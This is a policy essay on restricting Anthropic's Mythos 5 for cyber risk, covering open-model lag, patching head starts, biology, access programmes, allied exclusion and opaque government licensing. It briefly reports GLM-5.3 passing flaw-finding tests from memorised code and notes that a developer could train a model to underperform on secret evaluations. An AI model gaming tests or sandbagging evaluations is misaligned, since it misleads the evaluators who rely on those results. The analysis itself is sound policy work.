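Even if nobody ever broke Fable 5's safeguards, they would protect very little once attackers could download an equally capable model. Restricting Mythos 5 therefore only delays attackers' access to similar capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this delay "preparation time", in which defenders with the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The restriction also keeps a useful tool from honest people, so it is justified only if the delay is long enough and defenders use it.

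### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by testing an open-weight model, finding the earliest closed model that did equally well, and counting the months between the two releases. A June comparison in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows the limits of this method. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag can't be used to predict when an open model will reach that level.

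Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into its own index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. The gap in scores was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The same month, CAISI (2026) put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Both figures are for general ability, so they are only a rough guide to the lag in hacking ability.

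AISI tested the models' hacking ability directly in July. It gave them 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an experienced security expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. On one, which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

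The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI trusts these results less because it used only a few networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly better than the results suggest. A lag measured in months also leaves out price. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, so an attacker using GLM-5.2 could afford more than twice as many attempts on the same budget.

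A criminal who cannot afford large computers has to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year.

Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026), the company had trained it specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. In September, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best US models, including those open only to vetted users (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). In October, Barry used Epoch's combined index of hacking tests and estimated a longer lag for the same model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

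| Measured by | Date | Open model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best available since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, several tests combined | About 4 months |
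| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, several tests combined | 6–7 months |

The difference of two or three months between the last two rows matters because it roughly determines whether an open model has caught up with Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic first refused to offer the public. An open model that was four months behind in August would match the best models of April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. One that was six or seven months behind would match those of January or February, and between then and April AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

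### Attempts to match Mythos Preview

By June, some people thought the restriction was already pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, cited a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries. He took it to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users.

This was premature. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed US models. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3 in a joint preliminary assessment.

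The company Aisle also claimed in June that its AI security system was beating Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Aisle sells security tools, so it benefits from the comparison. Its claim concerns a whole system, which can include software that directs a model and checks its answers. If true, the claim would show that defenders can do a lot without Mythos, but not that a small model has the same ability by itself.

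Any such comparison depends on whether the researchers show the model the flawed code or make it search for the flaw. Suppose the hospital's patient-records software contains 10,000 functions (small blocks of code), one of which has a serious flaw. A model given only that function has to recognise the flaw, while a model given the whole program also has to dismiss 9,999 sound functions. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, it produces about 100 false alarms along with the real flaw. A small model could therefore pass the easier test and still be of little use to the hospital.

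The best evidence that an open model has caught up comes from Anthropic's own tests of GLM-5.3, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits for real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% of tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed at all of them.

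GLM-5.3 also searched a browser's JavaScript engine for a day, found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working exploit, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. This is closer to what made Mythos Preview alarming, because the model had to find the flaws before it could exploit them. But this was one session in which an expert chose the target, so it doesn't show how often GLM-5.3 would succeed where Mythos Preview did.

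Anthropic has an interest in these results, since a dangerous open model supports its case for safeguards and government testing. However, the results also suggest that Anthropic's own restriction on Mythos Preview kept the capability scarce for less than five months, which is unflattering to the company.

GLM-5.3 did less well in an independent test by the security company Irregular, completing 3 of 13 attack scenarios (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In about 80% of the successful flaw-finding runs that Irregular reviewed, the model's answer drew partly on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers a repaired version of a program can spot the flaw by comparison, but it can't do this for a flaw nobody has repaired yet. Tests that use known flaws can therefore make an open model seem closer to Mythos Preview than it is.

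Epoch AI points out that an attack requires both finding a flaw and building an exploit for it, and that most of the roughly fifteen hacking tests it gathered measure exploit building. The evidence that GLM-5.3 has nearly caught up with Mythos Preview is therefore fairly good for building exploits but much weaker for finding new flaws.

Anthropic has since launched better models, including Mythos 5 in June. If the four-to-seven-month lag also applied to Mythos 5, an open equivalent would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. AISI warned against assuming the same lag, because its July results do not show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

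Scarcity also depends on other developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump in the same month as Mythos Preview, and by June GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Mythos 5 on important tests, Axios reported. Anthropic's restriction would have achieved little if OpenAI had offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to everyone. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 while it tested the safeguards. But it planned to wait just two weeks, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then released the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them.

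### Finding flaws and fixing them

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the clearest example of a defender using the time well. In February 2026, before Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox, and Anthropic reported that Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla then tried Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws from the first evaluation, according to Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*.

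Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times its earlier monthly rate. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change both to more capable models and to much better techniques for directing them and filtering their results, so Mythos Preview does not account for all of it. Some of the improvement might have come from using those techniques with a public model.

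Few defenders can copy this success. Mozilla controls Firefox's code, employs people who understand it and can send updates straight to users. The hospital cannot repair its patient-records software, so it must wait for the maker's patch and then find time to install it.

Anthropic says participants across Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Users in its pilot later reported 129,000 flaws. Neither figure counts repairs. OpenAI's Daybreak is harder still to judge, because OpenAI offered praise from partners rather than measurements.

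Checking possible flaws can take more work than finding them. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites a paper on CyberGym, a widely used hacking test, in which AI systems caused 759 crashes. People examined the crashes and confirmed nine new flaws, about one for every 84 crashes. Glasswing's participants may do much better, but someone still has to separate serious flaws from harmless crashes before a software maker can use the reports.

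Finding flaws faster can also create a backlog. If a company confirms 100 flaws a month and repairs 60, it will have 160 known but unrepaired flaws after four months. It is still better off than if it had found none, because it has repaired 240.

Publishing a security patch can also help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong with the old version. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model produced eight working exploits. It produced another eight from 21 patches for the core of Windows, although it did not have the source code. Turning a patch into an exploit used to require scarce experts, which gave users more time to install the patch.

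Attackers no longer need Mythos to turn published fixes into working exploits. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive* (Ament, Edelman, Barry and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The exploits cost roughly $1,000 each and could have let an attacker read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who opened a malicious page.

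The patch gap is the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Restricting Mythos 5 does not close this gap, because attackers can already learn where to look from the published fix. Software makers can shorten the gap by delivering updates sooner, but a hospital that uses the software remains exposed until it installs them.

### What a head start is worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the speed of repairs. Suppose defenders start with a list of flaws and patch half of those remaining every h months. After a head start of L months,

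share patched = 1 − 2^(−L/h)

If h is two months, defenders have patched half the flaws after two months and three quarters after four. The table uses the two ends of AISI's range for L. The values of h are assumptions for a fast organisation and a slow one.

| Time to patch half the remaining flaws (h) | Patched after 4 months | Patched after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 75% | 91% |
| 6 months | 37% | 55% |

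The slow organisation patches less in seven months than the fast one does in four. If it halved its h to three months, it would patch 60% of its flaws in four months, more than it would if restriction lasted three months longer and h stayed the same. At its current pace, it would need about 20 months to patch 90%, far longer than any of the measured lags. An organisation that patches slowly loses most of the benefit of a head start, even if Anthropic chooses carefully who gets Mythos 5.

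Finding and checking the flaws also takes time. If it takes two of the four months, the fast organisation patches only 50% of them before attackers catch up, and the slow one 21%. During Z.ai's two-week delay, even defenders who already had a list of flaws could patch only 16% of them at the fast rate and 6% at the slow one.

The formula treats all flaws as equally serious. A sensible security team repairs the worst ones first, so patching 37% may remove much more than 37% of the danger. But an attacker may need only one flaw. If the hospital had 40 serious flaws and its suppliers were fast enough to patch 91% of them, three or four would remain. A head start makes attacks harder and rarer, but it can't make an organisation safe by a fixed date.

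### Why biology is different

Unlike a software flaw, the human body's vulnerability to a virus can't be fixed by sending out an update. Protection against a new disease could include vaccines, medicines, better air filtration and early detection, most of which take years to develop or install. If half the necessary protection took 24 months to put in place (again an assumed figure), a seven-month head start would allow time for only 18% of the total.

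That makes restriction less useful for preparation, but it may make delay itself more valuable. A software maker can often repair a flaw after an attack, while a released virus could keep spreading. If restricting Mythos 5's biological abilities prevented even one serious attempt during those seven months, it could be worthwhile even though defenders had finished very little.

The delay may also be shorter or longer than it is for hacking. AISI says nothing about other abilities can be inferred from its hacking results, and measuring the lag in general ability is a poor substitute for testing biology directly. Some of the knowledge is probably no longer scarce. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched its experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and later beat them by up to 60%. If open models have followed within a year or two, restricting Mythos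 5 can protect only the abilities it has beyond theirs, such as helping to design and troubleshoot experiments.

In biology, an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Controls on dangerous materials and on companies that make DNA to order can still work after somebody publishes an equally capable model. Governments could therefore use the months of restriction to strengthen those controls, which may be quicker than preparing a vaccine for every possible disease.

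### Measuring the next head start

Anthropic and OpenAI could show whether defenders are using the time that restriction gives them by publishing four dates for each serious flaw found with a restricted model: when the flaw was found, when it was confirmed, when a patch was released, and when most affected computers had the patch installed. They could publish totals while keeping the details of unrepaired flaws secret. These figures would replace the assumed h with a measured one. They would also show whether hospitals and other slow organisations benefit, or whether the benefit goes mainly to companies like Mozilla.

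An independent body could test whether open models have caught up with Mythos by giving them the programs that Glasswing participants searched, without revealing where the flaws are. The test should use flaws that participants have found but not yet disclosed, so that no model could have learned them in training. Each model should get the same budget, and people should check the results to count false alarms. If an open model found most of the same flaws, keeping Mythos from defenders would no longer give them much extra time. If it found one in ten, the restriction would still provide some protection, even if both models were equally good at writing exploits for flaws that researchers had pointed out.

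## Which defenders and countries are left out

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber defence tools. At the time, Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to about 200. Even if the true number in need is only 200,000, about one in a thousand had the model. The rest had to hope that someone with access would find the flaws in their software and that a patch would reach them in time.

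### The first users

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners in April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Before June, only the US and UK governments and around 50 American companies had access to the model, according to Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), a news summary on an Australian MP's website.

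The organisations that joined in June came from industries such as power, water and healthcare. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A company whose records software runs in thousands of hospitals might reach that figure, but no single hospital could. Choosing such companies is sensible when the list is short, because one repair by the software's maker protects every hospital that installs it. But this approach does little about problems in a hospital's own network, such as a server that nobody has updated.

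Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new participants, so outsiders cannot tell how many were hospitals or small firms.

| Date in 2026 | Model and arrangement | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing | About 50 partners, mostly American |
| April | Looser safeguards, through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as OpenAI planned it |
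| Early June | Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations |
| 12 June | Mythos 5, after the export directive | No customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5, for organisations on a government list | More than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6, in its preview | About 20 companies that the government had approved |
| October | Mythos 5.1, through the Cyber Verification Program | Organisations and individuals that pass Anthropic's checks |

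OpenAI reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers, so its larger numbers in April do not mean that it shared its strongest tools more widely.

### What small defenders can apply for

Small defenders gained a better chance of access in October, when Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised attacks. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight controls, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved to this top level.

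| Defender | Highest level open to it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital with no attack team of its own | Defense Access | An outside firm has to do the exploit work |
| Small testing firm | Red Team Access | Proof of its skills and strict security controls |
| Open-source maintainer applying alone | Defense Access | Time to deal with what the model finds |
| University research group | Red Team Access, through the university | The lists of evidence describe testing firms and in-house teams, not academic research |
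| Independent researcher | Defense Access | Anthropic does not accept individuals at higher levels |

The hospital from the earlier examples wants a working exploit against its patient-records software. Exploit development falls under Red Team Access, and Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. The firm needs approval for its own work and then a separate approval to serve customers. Anthropic aims to decide the first in two weeks and the second in about one, but says high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. The hospital receives a finished report and never uses the model itself. This process is good enough for a yearly test but much too slow during a break-in.

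A small testing firm can qualify with a recent credit in its own name in the public catalogue of software flaws. Without that or a similar credential, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, and show a client reference or other evidence of recent work. Every Red Team applicant must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. A bank probably does this already, but a firm with three employees may have to set it up just to apply.

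Price is a smaller obstacle. Defense Access works with an ordinary paid subscription, although customers on the cheapest plan pay extra for Mythos. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. An independent researcher can therefore get much more from Mythos than was possible in June, but still cannot use it to develop exploits.

Open-source maintainers have also received help without using the model. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious, according to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*. Security researchers checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 1,587 were real. Without this check, about one in every 11 reports to volunteer maintainers would have been a false alarm. Maintainers still have to repair the real flaws, and approving more users would bring them even more reports.

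### How the June restriction treated allies

The June directive made no exception for allies. Australian government security agencies lost access, and so did Australians working on AI in the United States.

Two weeks later, the Commerce Department partly replaced the nationality test with a list of organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the listed organisations, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign employees. A Canadian engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use the model again, but banks in Canada still had no access.

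Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter gave no such exemption for Fable 5. Formally, Anthropic's foreign staff could use the version with fewer safeguards four days before they could use the public version.

Companies with staff in several countries can also lose access for some employees even if their American office can still use the model. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the US government, alleging that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly harmed the business, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

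After the export controls had ended, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, wrote in its digest for the week to 10 July that Mythos 5 was still limited to trusted US organisations. By then, foreign partners had been without it for four weeks.

### What allied governments said and sought

Australia's government had been in Project Glasswing for only about ten days when the directive arrived, and much of the country's industry still had no access. In early June, those without access included all four of the country's largest banks, the electricity grid operator Transgrid and the health insurer Medibank, according to Capital Brief's *Confusion reigns as corporate Australia waits for Mythos*. These companies were waiting for Anthropic to give them access, so lifting the directive could not by itself have helped them.

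By September, Australia's cyber intelligence agency had "the most advanced frontier models available". But its head, Abigail Bradshaw, told a parliamentary inquiry that this access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia*. She wanted American companies to host models in Australia and suggested that the government could require early access for testing. Chris Crozier of the Defence Department said the military could not rely on foreign technology "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off".

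In November, US Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, said Australia should get priority access to the best American AI tools. She also said the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Her remarks appear in HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, an AI-assisted rewrite of a newspaper report by the Australian journalist James Massola.

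The rewrite wrongly says the administration partly reversed its order "after a couple of months". The first exemptions came after two weeks, and the order ended after 18 days. The rewrite also doesn't clearly distinguish two exclusions of Australia. Until June, Australia was missing from Anthropic's own list, although the White House had opposed a longer list in April. From 12 June, a government order kept Australia out.

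The United Kingdom had better access at first, since its government was among the earliest users and AISI tested Fable 5 before launch. British customers still lost access in June. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that a domestic American dispute was enough to cut them off, even if the US had no quarrel with Britain. Science Secretary Liz Kendall had spoken of "reducing over-dependencies", but the firm saw no British model that could compete with Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

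Other countries gained access through individual organisations. The June group included organisations in India, Japan, France, Germany, Canada and South Korea, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*. The Indian Express reported that an important Indian government cybersecurity agency had also gained access. Software maintainers in the European Union had a further reason to want help, because new duties to report flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September (TNW, 2026).

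Priority for the Five Eyes would not have covered most of these countries. In the week after the directive, leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Only the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada belong to both groups.

| Country | Named in Anthropic's June expansion | Five Eyes member | G7 member |
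|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France, Germany, Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
| India, South Korea | Yes | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No, but its government already had access | Yes | Yes |

A scheme limited to either group would have been narrower than the list Anthropic had already chosen. Intelligence sharing is a good reason to trust another government with secrets, but it is little help in judging whether a hospital in Seoul will handle a model responsibly.

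### Whether the restrictions send users to Chinese models

The risk-analysis company RANE warned that US limits on new models could help Chinese rivals win foreign sales. This is plausible, because a company that suddenly loses a supplier has a reason to find another, but the usage figures quoted alongside such warnings do not confirm the prediction.

ASPI's *China may be closing the AI gates* (2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Every week since February, Chinese models had handled more than 30% of the tokens that US companies sent through OpenRouter, with a peak of 46%, compared with an average of 11% over the previous year. The increase began four months before the June directive, so the directive cannot have started it. The figures also cover American companies, which the ban on foreign nationals did not target.

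Price is a simpler explanation. On one test of models working as agents, GLM-5.2 scored within a percentage point of Opus 4.8 at about a fifth of the cost. A company that switched to save money would probably have done so without any government intervention.

Public spending is no better evidence. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund is a real commitment to domestic AI, but the government had announced it by 14 June, two days after the directive, so it is very unlikely to have been a response. Australian officials reacted to their dependence by asking for more American AI on Australian soil. Bradshaw described Anthropic and OpenAI as "several leagues ahead" of their competitors, and her agency did not consider a cheaper Chinese model an acceptable substitute for the most demanding security work.

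Chinese models may not stay available either. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials were discussing limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including open-weight ones. According to ASPI's summary, one motive was fear that someone would use Mythos against China. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3's weights the following month.

A proper test of the claim would compare what foreign companies spent on American, Chinese and European models before and after 12 June, accounting for price and for new releases such as Kimi K3, which arrived only weeks later. The claim is more believable for ordinary business customers, who can choose among several good models, than for governments that want the strongest model for defence.

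### Nationality as a test of risk

The security case for the June ban starts with foreign military use. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Such users could work through a company in a friendly country, which is the best argument for a worldwide rule. American police also cannot arrest foreign intelligence officers in their own countries, as they could a criminal in the United States.

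The rule from the developers' case, which compares expected harm with expected benefit, shows when nationality is useful. Suppose that one in 5,000 foreign users is malicious and one in 10,000 American users is, and that each malicious user would do the same harm, H. An honest user gains B. These rates are invented. The developer should then block

- foreign users if H is more than 4,999 times B
- American users if H is more than 9,999 times B

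A ban on foreigners alone makes sense only if H is between those two values. If H is lower, nobody should lose access, and if it is higher, Americans should lose it too. Even in that narrow range, the ban would exclude 4,999 honest people for each malicious one.

Officials can reply that H is larger for malicious foreigners than for malicious Americans. A foreign military unit could use Mythos 5 to prepare attacks on a power grid, while a typical American criminal wants money. If H is ten times larger for malicious foreigners, the ban is justified over a much wider range. But this argument concerns a few hostile states and is no reason to expect the same harm from British or Australian users. A hostile state can also get around the ban with a stolen American account or a front company in Delaware.

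Nationality is also hard to check while somebody is using a model, as Anthropic found in June. Even a passport check identifies only the person who opened the account, not a colleague who borrows it. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data. That data would make it easier to apply a future ban without shutting out everyone, but Anthropic would also be collecting more personal data from people who pose no risk.

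For its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic asks what work applicants do and, at the higher levels, what proof they have. The published rules list no nationality requirement. Individuals must prove their identity, but they can use a driver's licence, which usually doesn't show citizenship. Once Anthropic knows that a tester works for an established firm with authorised contracts, knowing her nationality adds little, except perhaps where a hostile government could put pressure on her.

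### Remedies for exclusion

The easiest improvement would be to give people a right to apply and reasons for any refusal. Anthropic already lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but it does not promise an explanation in its published rules. A small firm that does not know whether it failed on its paperwork or its security controls may fix the wrong thing. Reasons could help a criminal improve a false application, so Anthropic might withhold details of suspected misuse, but it could still safely tell an honest applicant that a certificate had expired. This remedy would not help people who are not allowed to apply at all.

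National institutes could help defenders who are too small to use the model well. An agency such as Australia's could scan the software that its hospitals share and send them a short list of repairs. Existing agreements do not provide for this. In May, the UK and Australian AI institutes agreed to share information about model capabilities and research on testing, and to consider staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. A government can learn from shared test results what attackers may soon be able to do, but the results do not give a hospital the model or repair its software. An institute that relies on an American host would also lose access in another shutdown.

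Subsidies have so far gone mostly to the first partners. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing and other participants, including some of the world's richest companies, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source work, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Credits cover the use of Claude, but they don't pay a volunteer to check a repair or help a hospital hire someone who can install it. Grants for staff time would probably help these defenders more.

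Anthropic is also working with other companies to build Mythos 5 into security products that defenders already use. Like Claude Security, these products could help many organisations that never apply for access, but only with the tasks their makers planned for.

Allied agreements address the risk that an American order could cut off a whole country. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* argues that Australia cannot afford to compete and should try to influence how the US shares its models. Hosting the models in Australia would reduce the risk from a broken connection but not from a legal order to their American owner. Michael Shoebridge, a former Australian intelligence official, similarly argues that training American-owned models locally would not give Australia ownership or control of them, and that its agencies can already buy access,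 according to HeadTopics' *Defence Report Accuses Big Tech of Using National Security*. He made the argument in a report for Australia's recording industry, which opposes the copyright changes that AI companies want in return for training models there.

They could buy access in June too, but a contract with Anthropic could not override the Commerce Department. A useful agreement would therefore have to bind the US government. The government's 26 June letter offers a model, since it exempted named organisations and their foreign staff while the wider controls stayed in force. Washington could agree in advance to exempt allied cyber agencies and essential services from any future order, unless it had evidence against a particular organisation. This would protect Australia's intelligence agency and perhaps its grid operator. A country without an agreement would still have to depend on Anthropic's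 choices or keep an open-weight model ready on its own machines.

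## Whether a government can be held to account as gatekeeper

An exemption for allied agencies would be worth little unless someone could make the US government honour it. An American hospital that officials leave off an access list and a developer whose model they hold back have the same problem. Each needs to know the rule, learn the reason for the decision, and have someone else review it. Critics say that in 2026 the United States acquired a licensing system for AI models that offers none of this.

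### Licensing in all but name

In August the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the steps taken so far had together created a licensing regime, though it conceded that no single step had done so. It said the president now determined which standards a model must meet, who got it early and when the public could have it. Adam Conner wrote that article and repeated the argument in the journal Lawfare in October, so the two pieces represent one author's view.

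Critics on the right agree. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute spoke of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. On 26 June, the day the GPT-5.6 preview opened, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement involuntary licensing and said that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence.

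thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, attributes that essay to Dean Ball, the former White House adviser. Ball has since announced that he is leaving the foundation for OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He therefore has an interest in how the government treats OpenAI's releases, though his complaint about unknown requirements doesn't depend on it.

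The White House answers that the scheme is voluntary. An official called it voluntary again when announcing that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Another official had told CNBC in July that the White House does not approve companies' releases.

The order's wording only partly supports this answer. It says that its section on frontier models does not authorise licensing, which leaves agencies free to use other powers. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, also says that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials forced a developer to wait for permission, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order.

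The strongest support for the charge comes from June, when the Commerce Department forced two models offline and officials cleared OpenAI's customers one by one. The support is weaker in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated as more dangerous, without any visible government approval. On the public evidence, the government has used the power to license twice and has kept it in reserve since. A developer could test whether "voluntary" is accurate by releasing a powerful model against officials' wishes, but no such case is public.

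Developers also have reasons to agree to government review. The New York Times reported that in June the administration pressed Meta, then the last large holdout, to accept review of its models, according to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #4*. Meta said it hoped to sign soon. The same post says government purchasing adds pressure, because agencies can write such requirements into contracts and contractors must pass them on to their suppliers.

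### Criteria that outsiders cannot read

The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework describing the procedure is unclassified, but the White House won't publish it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. At the August meeting, the White House did not let companies scan or photograph the final version, so even the companies have largely been working from memory, according to Axios. The final text also lacked a process for companies to report publicly on incidents a model causes before release.

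The White House gave Semafor no reason for keeping the framework private. The government does have a good reason to hide the tests themselves. If the NSA published the programs it uses to measure hacking ability, attackers could learn which flaws it knows about. A developer could also train its model to do badly on those programs while keeping the same skill elsewhere. Publishing how long a review can last would create neither risk. One Semafor columnist compared the secrecy unfavourably with drug approval and car safety tests, and suspected that officials did not yet have much of a method.

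*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes publishing the threshold and keeping the tests classified. Export controls have long worked this way. The government published the encryption key length or computer performance that triggered a control, so companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods secret.

For AI, the public rule might cover any model that can take over a typical company network without human help. The NSA would not disclose which networks it used for testing. A developer could build its own test network and roughly predict whether the rule would cover its model. This would be less reliable than measuring a key, because a model's score depends on how much time and computing power the tester gives it.

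A published threshold would also tempt developers to stop just below it. De Mooy therefore treats any threshold as a first screen, to be combined with tests for dangerous abilities and checks on later training. She also wants officials to be able to update the criteria. She objects to relying on computing power alone because a small amount of further training can make a finished model more dangerous.

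### Decisions without an appeal

Anthropic got its models back by negotiating directly with senior officials. A start-up with 30 employees would probably struggle to get such meetings.

De Mooy wants the government to give written reasons for every decision, with secret material removed, and to allow appeals to a different government authority. She also wants a fixed time limit on the review, after which the developer may release the model unless officials cite a specific legal power to stop it. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that it is unclear what happens under the current order if the government and the developer still disagree after 30 days.

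De Mooy's time limit would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. But if the testers were overworked, a dangerous model could reach the public on the 31st day, before they had finished examining it. The limit is safe only if the government has enough testers, or can get an emergency extension from a judge.

A right of appeal for developers would not help the hospital from the earlier examples. If officials left it off a list of approved users, the developer might not appeal for the sake of one customer. The hospital would need its own right to be told why and to have the decision reconsidered. De Mooy also asks for published criteria for access. Officials could publish these without naming the approved organisations, since a list of names would show criminals whose accounts to steal.

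### Favour and retaliation

A government that keeps a private list of who can use a model can use that list to reward friends. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. It also imagines the president holding back one company's model while allowing the release of one from a rival in which his family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened.

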